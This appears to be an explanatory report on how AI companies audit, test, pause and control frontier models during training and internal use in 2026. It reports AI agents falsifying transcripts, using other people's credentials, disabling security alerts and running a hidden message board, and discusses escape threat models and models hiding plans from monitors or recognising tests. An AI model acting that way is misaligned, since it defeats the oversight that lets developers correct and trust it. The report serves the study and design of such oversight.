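Apollo argues that auditors can no longer rely on a model's answers, or even on its written reasoning. It wants them to have "white-box" access to the calculations inside the model as it produces an answer. Auditors could then look for patterns that indicate awareness of a test or an intention to deceive. Apollo also wants them to be able to suppress such patterns and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased.

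Apollo's rule of thumb is that outside evaluators should get the same access as a company's own evaluators, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Companies worry about leaks, and Apollo accepts that evaluators may have to work in isolated facilities. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from better access, but its inconclusive results on Astra support its case. The main uncertainty is how reliably researchers can recognise deception from a model's internal calculations.

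White-box access also makes earlier audits more useful. Auditors could compare successive checkpoints to see when a tendency first appeared, which might point to the training that caused it. Auditors who see only the finished model may find the tendency but will struggle to explain it.

### Internal audit and embedded evaluators

A company can also create an internal audit team, which checks the work of other teams and reports to the board rather than to the managers whose decisions it examines. The team is there all year and can see confidential material without a new contract. But its members depend on the company for their jobs, and the public rarely sees their findings, so they are better placed to catch problems early than to convince outsiders that there are none.

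The embedded evaluators that Amodei called for in September 2026 are meant to combine this kind of access with independence. Anthropic promised to bring them in, and OpenAI said it would too.

Anthropic was the first to give an outside evaluator employee-level access. By 15 October, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may question these redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

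Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Earlier in October, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

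OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The first assessments focus on models in training and internal use. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, with access to checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems. It will assess four of OpenAI's claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

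Independence is a problem at both companies, because they choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's first choice was the consultancy Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with it. A firm that hopes to sell more of a company's products has a reason to assess that company leniently. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. It also reports that a group of evaluators has published a letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

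Embedded evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

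### When an audit becomes an upstream control

An embedded evaluator who finds a serious problem during training can't stop the training run. The agreements protect the evaluator's right to report the problem, but they don't require the company to act on it. Publicity may make the company act, especially if it is about to sell shares. Publicity is less effective when the finding depends on confidential details or comes out months later.

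An audit becomes an upstream control when the company can't take a particular step in training or internal use until the auditors have reported and their findings meet a standard set in advance. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began to require that Astra models pass alignment tests before internal use, and then go through a period of restricted use before most employees could have them as coding agents. This rule is an upstream control, but it doesn't involve outside auditors. OpenAI designs the tests and decides what counts as a pass. METR provides independent scrutiny at Anthropic, but no decision has to wait for its findings. Anthropic could combine independent auditing with a binding rule by, for example, waiting for METR's assessment before it lets a new model start training jobs on its own.

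Giving evaluators a general veto has drawbacks. Six people can't review every experiment at a large company, and waiting for them would slow research. Employees may be less candid with someone who can halt their project. Evaluators might also find it harder to criticise the results of a step they had approved. These objections are weaker if only a few major steps need approval, such as the first wide internal use of a more capable model.

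Timing would still be difficult. Apollo can check whether a model attempted subversion during internal use only after that use has begun, so this part of its work could hold back a later model but not the one it studied. Before employees start to use a model, Apollo could in principle check how it was trained, but its assessment at OpenAI will take four months, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra.

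## Controls on training runs

A company can set conditions on its own training runs long before an outside auditor would normally see the model. Before a run starts, the company can require a forecast of the model's abilities, a written argument that the run is safe, and secure computers. During the run, it can test checkpoints and stop training if the results are bad. When the run ends, it can keep employees from using the model until someone has reviewed the results. Most of the public evidence about these requirements comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which write their own rules and decide whether they have followed them.

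### Forecasts and secure facilities

Some precautions take a long time to build, so a company needs to forecast what a model will be able to do before training it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires staff to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a capability threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. If OpenAI expects a model to pose a severe risk even during development, it also chooses a checkpoint to assess. If the forecast is too low, the company takes neither step and may not discover its mistake until it tests the finished model.

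Forecasting is hard, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made clear in a November 2026 post. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the perplexity scores of the company's models, which measure how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens (words or parts of words). OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, the usual choice, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.5. OpenAI's models showed major new abilities in hacking and mathematics when the logarithm was below 0.8, a perplexity of about 2.2.

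So small changes in the score went with large changes in ability, and Pachocki writes that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he also said OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. A company with this kind of forecast knows that new abilities are likely but not which tests to run, so it should prepare for a more dangerous model than it expects.

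Security has to be ready when training starts, because even the first checkpoint is worth stealing if the model is good enough. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters to train and run its most sensitive models, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Before using a significant new algorithm in training, it also assesses how the algorithm affects safety and monitoring. For example, a new design might let a model reason without writing its thoughts down, which could make the model more capable but leave monitors with no reasoning to read. Rejecting such a design before the run is much easier than dealing with the model afterwards.

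OpenAI had to tighten its security after work had begun. In August 2026 it stopped many jobs that used its Astra models until it could move them to safer systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the stricter standards required substantial engineering and significantly delayed research. OpenAI prioritized moving its safety and alignment research, which probably reduced the delay to work on safeguards.

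### Safety cases for training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specified activity is acceptably safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) applies the idea to decisions about developing a system as well as deploying it. A safety case must explain why test results justify going ahead, so a good result alone is not enough.

At the end of September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for RL, and described safety cases as the goal it was working toward. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines have three parts: training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. They include these requirements:

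- People as well as AI agents should check the training data, and graders should penalise models that cheat.
- Developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further work.
- Developers should store agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can alter. (In the July attack, agents had falsified parts of some transcripts.)
- A priority alert should reach a person on call and automatically pause the run.

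The guidelines cover only RL. They don't apply to internal deployment or release.

Suppose a company wants to spend 40 days training a model that is good at hacking. Its safety case might claim that no agent will harm anyone outside the company during the run, because the model is unlikely to try to escape, couldn't get out if it tried, and would be stopped by staff in time if it did get out. To support the second reason, the company reports that its strongest existing models spent two weeks trying to break out and failed.

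That evidence is valid on the first day of the run, but by day 40 the model in training may be a better hacker than any of the models that failed. The company could therefore repeat the exercise with new checkpoints, as OpenAI's guidelines recommend, and agree in advance that the safety case expires and the run stops if a checkpoint's hacking score passes a certain level.

The company also has to consider whether its three protections could fail together. If each has a one-in-ten chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand. But a model that tries to escape may also hide its plans from the monitor. If the same deception defeats every protection, the chance that all three fail could be close to one in ten.

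OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for any research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. This is much broader than a review before release. It also creates a lot of paperwork, and reviewers with long queues may start to approve safety cases because they resemble earlier ones.

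### Whether AI safety cases deserve the name

Safety cases get much of their authority from their use in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say AI researchers have borrowed the term but left out much of the method. They still think safety cases could help with AI, but success in other industries is no reason to trust an AI safety case that doesn't use the methods that worked there.

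Their main complaint is that most work on AI safety cases starts with a finished model and justifies deploying it on the grounds that nobody has found a serious problem with it. Engineers normally begin a safety case when they start to design a system and keep revising it until the system goes out of use. In aerospace, tests are only one part of the argument. An engine is safe because its designers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the safety case records those decisions.

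A safety case for a training run starts earlier, which partly answers this objection. But Feakins and colleagues also object to writing a separate safety case for each stage, such as one for pre-training alone, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. OpenAI's guidelines have this problem because they cover only RL. If a model learned to recognise tests during pre-training, the RL team might read its good behaviour as evidence of safety. To avoid this, the safety case for each stage could list its assumptions about earlier stages, and someone could check them before the next run.

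Another danger is "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a formality that confirms a decision the company has already made. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, has criticised safety cases for their effect on how people reason, and thinks developers should focus on collecting evidence. This seems a serious risk, since an employee whose job is to show that a run is safe has little reason to look for signs that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Pachocki has called for developers to agree on standards for red-teaming safety cases before first use, which means having people look for flaws in the argument. That would help if those people gained nothing from the run going ahead.

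It is also hard to put a number on the risk. *Safety cases*, a set of sketches by Anthropic researchers, says that a safety case should ideally give an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe from training or deployment, but that a mathematical guarantee is probably infeasible. Testing alone would take a very long time to establish a low limit. If a company runs a test n times and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. To show that fewer than one attempt in a million ends in an escape, it would need about three million attempts without an escape.

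The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in training, which is doubtful because the model may recognize that it is being tested. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. For now, a safety case for a training run is useful for identifying the assumptions a company relies on, but it is poor evidence that the probability of a disaster is low.

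### How often to test checkpoints

Some early safety frameworks set a fixed schedule for testing a model during training. In 2023 OpenAI promised to evaluate its models at every twofold increase in "effective compute", as quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. Effective compute adjusts the amount of computation for better algorithms, so a more efficient method counts as more computation. Anthropic's first policy, published the same year, set the interval at a fourfold increase.

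The interval between tests determines how long a new capability can go unnoticed. Suppose the computation used in a run grows from C to 64C, with tests at 4C, 16C and 64C. If a dangerous capability appears just after the test at 16C, nobody sees it until the test at 64C, after the company has used another 48C, or 75% of the final total. If the run takes 100 days at a steady speed, the tests fall on about day 6, day 25 and day 100, and the capability can go unnoticed for about 75 days.

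More generally, if the company tests every time computation grows by a factor of k, the longest possible gap is 1 − 1/k of the total computation at the next test. The table compares some schedules for the same run.

| When the company tests | Number of tests from C to 64C | Longest gap, as a share of the final total |
|---|---|---|
| Every fourfold increase | 3 | 75% |
| Every twofold increase | 6 | 50% |
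| Every 41% increase | 12 | 29% |
| Every additional 8C | 8 | 12.5% |

Testing at equal steps works better here because proportional schedules put most of the tests early in the run. If the company tests each time the computation used doubles, it runs five of its six tests in the first half. Proportional intervals make sense for research, since a noticeable improvement often requires multiplying the computation. For safety, the company also needs to limit how long it can train a dangerous model without knowing. It could start with proportional intervals and switch to equal steps once the new model is nearly as capable as its best existing one.

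*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* gives another reason for shorter intervals. It cites research in which in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, fully emerged over a fivefold increase in computation. It argues that something else could change a model's risks over a threefold increase or less, which would make Anthropic's interval potentially unsafe. Testing at every doubling guarantees at least one test within any threefold increase, which testing at every fourfold increase does not. One example of a harmless ability doesn't show how quickly dangerous ones emerge, but it is a good reason not to assume that they emerge slowly.

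A test can also miss an ability that the checkpoint already has. A model partway through training may not follow instructions well, so it can fail a task it could do after a little more training. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, staff addressed this by fine-tuning models (briefly training them further on a particular kind of task) for dangerous capabilities before testing them, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, an early assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum. The 2025 framework treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower limit on what the model can do.

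Thorough tests at every checkpoint would be expensive, so OpenAI uses automated tests first and can follow them with "deep dives", such as tests by human experts. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes designing the cheaper tests around a very hard one, called a limit eval. In the paper's example, the model guides an amateur through a harmless task that is as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. If the cheaper tests are well designed, a model that fails them would almost certainly fail the limit eval too. A company could then run the cheaper tests at every checkpoint and run the limit eval only on a model that passes them.

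A schedule based on pre-training progress would miss much of what happens later. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pre-training scores despite being almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. RL therefore needs its own schedule, which could be based on the number of days elapsed or tasks attempted.

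OpenAI's 2025 framework sets no fixed interval for testing. The company chooses an "appropriate checkpoint" when its forecasts justify one. This avoids pointless tests, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has skipped a test if it never said when the test was due.

### OpenAI's rule on halting development

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, allowed the company to continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or below, according to SD Times' *OpenAI creates a framework for understanding and dealing with the risks*. The company could release only models at "medium" or below. The 2025 version dropped the lower levels and kept two thresholds, High and Critical. High means that a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical means that it could introduce an unprecedented kind of threat.

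OpenAI's framework requires safeguards while a Critical model is in development. It also says OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This applies to biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement.

A model reaches Critical for self-improvement if it is a research agent with superhuman ability, or if it causes a generational improvement, such as from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (OpenAI's example is four weeks). Under the second condition, the faster pace must also last for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI could produce three new generations before that condition applied. The first condition could trigger a halt much earlier, but OpenAI would have to decide what counts as superhuman.

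On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical. The company paused Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue.

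This restriction was real but narrower than a halt to all development. The framework's wording allows a narrower restriction, because "cannot rule out" is not the same as a finding that the model is Critical. The halt also lasts only until OpenAI has specified a suitable standard, which it can do itself. But under the framework, OpenAI should also add extra safeguards to any model it forecasts will become Critical, and it did add them. The episode suggests that the rule led OpenAI to act before it was certain, but left it a lot of freedom to decide how much to stop.

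In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. On 18 August, 11 days after the assessment of Astra, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds from a framework that largely dated to 2023. OpenAI wanted to add protections earlier in development and strengthen monitoring throughout.

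There were good reasons to rewrite the rules, since the Hugging Face attack had exposed dangers that the old ones handled badly. However, a company that writes a standard when a valuable model is about to cross the threshold may be tempted to write one that the model can meet. A Critical standard would be easier to trust if OpenAI had published it before having a model that might need it.

Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends what to do, and the company's top leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. This arrangement suits decisions that can wait for a meeting, but someone must be able to stop a run at once if it goes wrong overnight. Under OpenAI's August rule, staff should pause the run after a severe alert unless they can quickly show that the alert is false. For the rule to work,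 the person on call must be able to stop a very expensive run without fear for their career, and shouldn't be responsible for finishing it on time.

### The pauses of 2026 and their costs

In the second half of 2026 both companies stopped or delayed important training work.

| Company | Work paused or delayed | Announced | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training on its latest models intended for release | 18 August | Two weeks |
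| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | 18 August | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | 31 August | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | September | 11 days |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next frontier model | 30 November | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face attack and the early results on Astra. The company used the time to strengthen its research systems and expand monitoring. It then did smaller runs to test the models' behavior and the safeguards before it started the largest run. This was a stage review as defined here, because the large run depended on evidence from the small ones. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that work could not proceed until it met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten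 AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

IT之家 reported that the September halt, which followed a training agent's contact with an outside chatbot, lasted 11 days. Together, the halt and the earlier two-week pause took up 25 of the 73 days from the discovery of the Hugging Face attack to the end of the halt. The interruptions were substantial, but they covered different work, so OpenAI lost less than a third of its research over that period.

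Anthropic's August pause affected RL environments, the simulated settings and tasks in which a model practises. Its November decision delayed a large training run that had not yet started. Amodei said that Anthropic had raised the standards it had to meet before training, and that no incident had prompted the delay. According to Mathur, the company moved over 100 more employees to safety projects and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but even a few serious ones would be a good reason to wait before creating more valuable weights.

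After a pause, a company can resume training from a saved checkpoint, so it keeps the work already done. The main drawbacks of a pause are that it takes up engineers' time, may leave computers idle, and lets competitors gain ground. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. He puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, so the same delay would use up between about an eighth and a quarter of that.

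The delay may cost Anthropic less than six weeks of progress. Smaller research projects at the company are continuing during the delay, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. If those projects produce better training methods, the January run may yield a better model than the November run would have. The delay would then set the company back less, but it would also slow the growth of AI's abilities less than its length suggests.

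Monitoring requires extra computation for as long as it continues. OpenAI estimates that it adds 20% to the inference computation being monitored. Inference is the computation a model uses to produce its output, which in RL includes all its attempts at tasks. The total computation for a run rises by less than 20%, because some of the run's computation goes into adjusting the model. If inference makes up 70% of a run and OpenAI monitors all of it, the total rises by 14%. A 50-day run would then take 57 days on the same computers, so two such runs would lose as much time as the August pause. That delay seems reasonable in exchange for noticing a break-in early, and it is easier to plan for than an emergency halt.

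In November, OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage it suffered from the September pause as a reason for industry-wide standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Such standards would keep careful companies from falling behind less careful ones. This is a fair point, although OpenAI would benefit if its rivals had to stop too.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

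Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy* assigned models to AI Safety Levels, each with required safeguards. The policy said that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety measures fell behind. This commitment did not depend on what Anthropic's rivals did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, no longer contained it.

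Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The argument from competition is weaker for many of the dangers of training than for misuse after release. If several companies sell models that can help someone make a biological weapon, one company's pause does little, because the buyer can go to another company. But if an agent might escape from Anthropic's own computers, Anthropic can remove that danger by stopping the run, whatever its competitors do. Stopping the run also prevents the theft of weights it would have produced. The argument still has some force, because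 a less careful company might reach the same capability first and lose control of its own model.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly and in advance. But he argues that the company broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other's commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, supported the change because he thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. In 2024, he had described how companies could commit to delaying development if a model reached a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready. He noted that his paper did not address enforcement, which turned out to be the weak point.

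Anthropic had changed a commitment before as its models improved. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025, it had not fully defined the fourth level, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original policy, and that the current one contained capability thresholds for the fourth level. The current policy still lacked the detailed tests for warning signs that the company had promised.

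OpenAI's framework also lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, but it sets more conditions. OpenAI must first confirm the facts, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that overall risk will not meaningfully increase. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Critics can check OpenAI's actions against these conditions, but OpenAI still decides whether it has met them.

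Under version 3.0, Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months and keeps a roadmap of safety goals. Senior figures, including the chief executive and the board, must approve major advances in capability. In a second post on the policy, Mowshowitz calls it a plan of action and not a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. Anthropic does publish an archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, of goals it has completed or meaningfully modified, including one for testing its safeguards that it finished almost three months early.

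Since dropping the pledge, Anthropic has paused some RL work and postponed its next large training run. In August, OpenAI's framework still contained a rule on halting development, yet OpenAI stopped only part of its work on Astra. A company's written promise is therefore a poor guide to whether it will pause. But all of these pauses were short, and no less careful rival overtook either company during them. The old pledge would have mattered most if a rival had been overtaking Anthropic, and nothing that happened in 2026 shows what Anthropic would do in that situation.

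Amodei has written that Anthropic will extend its current delay if it is "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". He has also said that the company would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Anthropic itself would make both judgments. METR's staff inside the company may be able to see how much progress it has made by January, but Anthropic does not need their agreement to start the run.

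## Controls on the use of models inside the company

After a training run, employees can start using the new model long before customers can, and they may get a version that customers never will. Some researchers work with helpful-only versions, which comply with every request. Even the ordinary version may not have completed its safety and alignment training while it is still in development, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

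Models in internal use at OpenAI can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI regards the move from the sandbox to this wider access as a major change in risk.

Other industries have rules that apply before a product is released. Stix and colleagues studied how governments regulate dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides, which they consider most like AI in how fast and irreversibly harm can spread. They found that the rules often limit who inside an organisation may handle the material and how. For example, a laboratory that keeps a dangerous virus has to control who enters the room, even if it never sells a product.

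### Three schemes for internal use

Stix and colleagues made five recommendations in April 2025. Companies should:

- extend their safety frameworks to internal use, with tests for scheming before that use begins;
- decide who may use the most advanced systems, and under what conditions;
- set up a board and a team to supervise internal deployment;
- share important safety information with selected employees and government agencies;
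- prepare emergency plans with governments.

The measures are meant to overlap, so that one can catch what another misses. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer companies energy and better security in return for openness about internal systems.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, makes four recommendations for companies whose AI agents do much of the research. The recommendations came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and the paper's authors work in several countries, at organisations including Redwood Research and China's Tsinghua University. By the time agents automate most internal research and engineering, a developer should thoroughly understand how its systems are trained and tested, and be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power. By the time agents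 can rapidly improve AI to the point of catastrophe, the developer should also tell its government promptly about new catastrophic risks, and have security strong enough to stop people or AI systems from stealing its software.

Clymer and colleagues say a company has reached the earlier of these two thresholds if giving up its agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. Suppose N employees each produce m times as much with agents as without them. Giving up the agents would reduce output by (m − 1)N, and laying off half the staff would reduce it by mN/2. The first loss is larger when m is more than 2. The median answer in Anthropic's March 2026 staff poll was about 4, so Anthropic may already have crossed this threshold, although its employees were only estimating.

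The later threshold is much more speculative, and Clymer and colleagues accept that AI may never reach it. Agents would have to achieve catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with help from only a handful of people and less than 100 times the computation that leading developers use for training. The paper describes both thresholds as communication tools, not automatic triggers for action. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most of the safety practices take over two years to prepare, so a company that began when the paper came out would still be preparing in April 2027.

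OpenAI's scheme of 18 November 2026 describes what the company says it already does. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. During research, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's behaviour, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. In internal deployment the model leaves the sandbox, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and monitoring.

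| | Stix and colleagues | Clymer and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposal | Workshop consensus | Company policy |
| When the measures apply | Before and during internal use | Before agents reach each threshold | At every stage, with a review between stages |
| Main worries | Scheming, hidden concentration of power | Sabotage, misuse of computing power, progress too fast for safeguards | Harmful actions by models with wide access |
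| Who supervises | A dedicated board and team | The developer, with government kept informed | Company reviewers, overseen by a board committee |
| Who learns of the risks | Selected employees and government agencies | The developer's home government | The public, where OpenAI judges disclosure possible and appropriate |

These schemes would work best together. OpenAI's reviews apply even to a model that has contributed nothing to AI research, which is useful because such a model can still attack outsiders. But OpenAI writes the tests and judges the results itself. Clymer and colleagues go further on automated research, where an agent can affect the next model without leaving the company's computers.

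### The review before first use

Suppose a company with 2,000 technical employees has finished training R, a model that is good at AI research. It plans to introduce R in three steps.

| Step | Employees | Tasks per day | What R can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited trial, 10 working days | 20 | 1,000 | A copy of some code, without internet access |
| Wider trial, 10 working days | 200 | 10,000 | Shared code, with a person approving each change |
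| Wide internal use | 2,000 | 100,000 | Shared code, Slack and the internet, but not training jobs |

Before the limited trial, reviewers have to decide whether R is safe enough for 20 people to use with those permissions. This is easier to judge than whether R is safe in general. The reviewers can reject the trial, approve it, or approve it with less access. They should agree before it starts on what evidence they will require to approve the wider trial, because it will be harder to set a strict standard once 20 researchers are relying on the model.

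At this point OpenAI tests both a model's alignment and its "monitorability", which is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay employees' earlier coding sessions, as OpenAI did with Astra. If R scored well on alignment but poorly on monitorability, that might justify a smaller trial, because the company would have more trouble noticing if the alignment score was wrong.

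OpenAI's rules on early review have become firmer. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, said that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including during development, which allowed early review but did not require it. The November scheme requires it, although OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group of company leaders "may" review the decision but doesn't always have to.

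Stix and colleagues propose that the company write a system card for R before internal use begins and share it with selected employees and government agencies. These readers could then object before the company starts using R. A public system card usually appears on release day, after the company has decided to release the model.

### Who may use the model, and for what

Stix and colleagues want companies to give employees different levels of access according to need, possibly with security clearance for the highest. In R's limited trial, 20 researchers might use the ordinary version while two members of the safety team use the helpful-only version. The company should also limit what employees use the model for. The researchers might use R to fix bugs and analyse experiments, but not to write safety tests or choose training data for the next model until the company knows more about R's mistakes.

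OpenAI's internal models have the same arrangement of classifiers against hacking and biological weapons as its public ones. thezvi describes the controls on internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra as similar to those on external use. The classifiers are a sensible protection against an employee who asks for help with a weapon. They would do less to stop an agent from making a harmful change to training code, because they would not block an ordinary request to improve the code.

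Letting only a few senior people use the best model reduces the risk of careless or malicious use by everyone else, but it also creates the kind of small group that Stix and colleagues fear could use AI to gain power. A company can guard against both risks if people outside the group can see what its members do with the model. Executives should follow the same rules as other employees and should not be able to delete the records of how the model is used.

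### What the model may do

An employee with permission to use R can still give it too much access. If R works through an engineer's account, it may be able to do everything the engineer can, including things unrelated to the task. The company can instead give R its own account with only the permissions each task needs, and remove those permissions when the task ends. A separate account would also let the company tell whether the engineer or R made a change.

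After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reduced "standing privileges", the permissions that a user or program holds all the time. According to Help Net Security, it also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and assessed paused research jobs individually before letting them run code again. For internal coding, OpenAI generally requires employees to use Auto-Review, a system that checks for potentially risky actions and sends them back to the user for a decision. An agent can do routine work alone but has to ask before taking an action such as deleting a database.

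Permissions matter because a model can misunderstand an instruction without intending any harm. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages, which it took to include notifications from the monitoring system. More careful wording might have prevented this mistake, but blocking agents from changing their own monitoring would have prevented it however the agent read the instruction.

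Auditing agents at OpenAI, which try to provoke misbehaviour, have also found models using other people's credentials to finish a task. So giving R a restricted account isn't enough if R can find a password for a less restricted one. During the trial, the company should keep passwords out of the code and messages that R can read, and use credentials that expire quickly.

### Records and incident duties

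The company should keep a record of each task R does, showing which version of R did it, who requested it, what permissions R had and what R changed. If the company later finds a certain kind of error in R's code, it can use these records to find the other code R wrote and check it for the same error. Without them, it may have to check everything produced during the trial, including work by people and older models.

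Outside reviewers need good records even more, because they know little about what the company does informally. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that none of the embedded assessors OpenAI has brought in to assess its safeguards has access to the company's Slack. Internally deployed models can have that access. OpenAI has good reasons to keep employees' conversations confidential, but it is hard to argue that Slack is too sensitive for six vetted evaluators but safe for a new model. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

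Records help in an emergency only if the people handling it see them. At OpenAI, the managers who handled the related incident in July had not heard about the agents' message board. A company could prevent this by making one person responsible for all incident reports and requiring that person to check for earlier cases before anyone resumes the work.

OpenAI now investigates every safeguard failure, whether or not it causes harm. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreements. This lets junior employees raise problems their managers would prefer to ignore, but company leaders still make the final decision. Clymer and colleagues also propose that companies quickly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic risks, including those they find in agents that only employees use. Governments could verify these reports by interviewing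 technical staff or continually testing internal models themselves.

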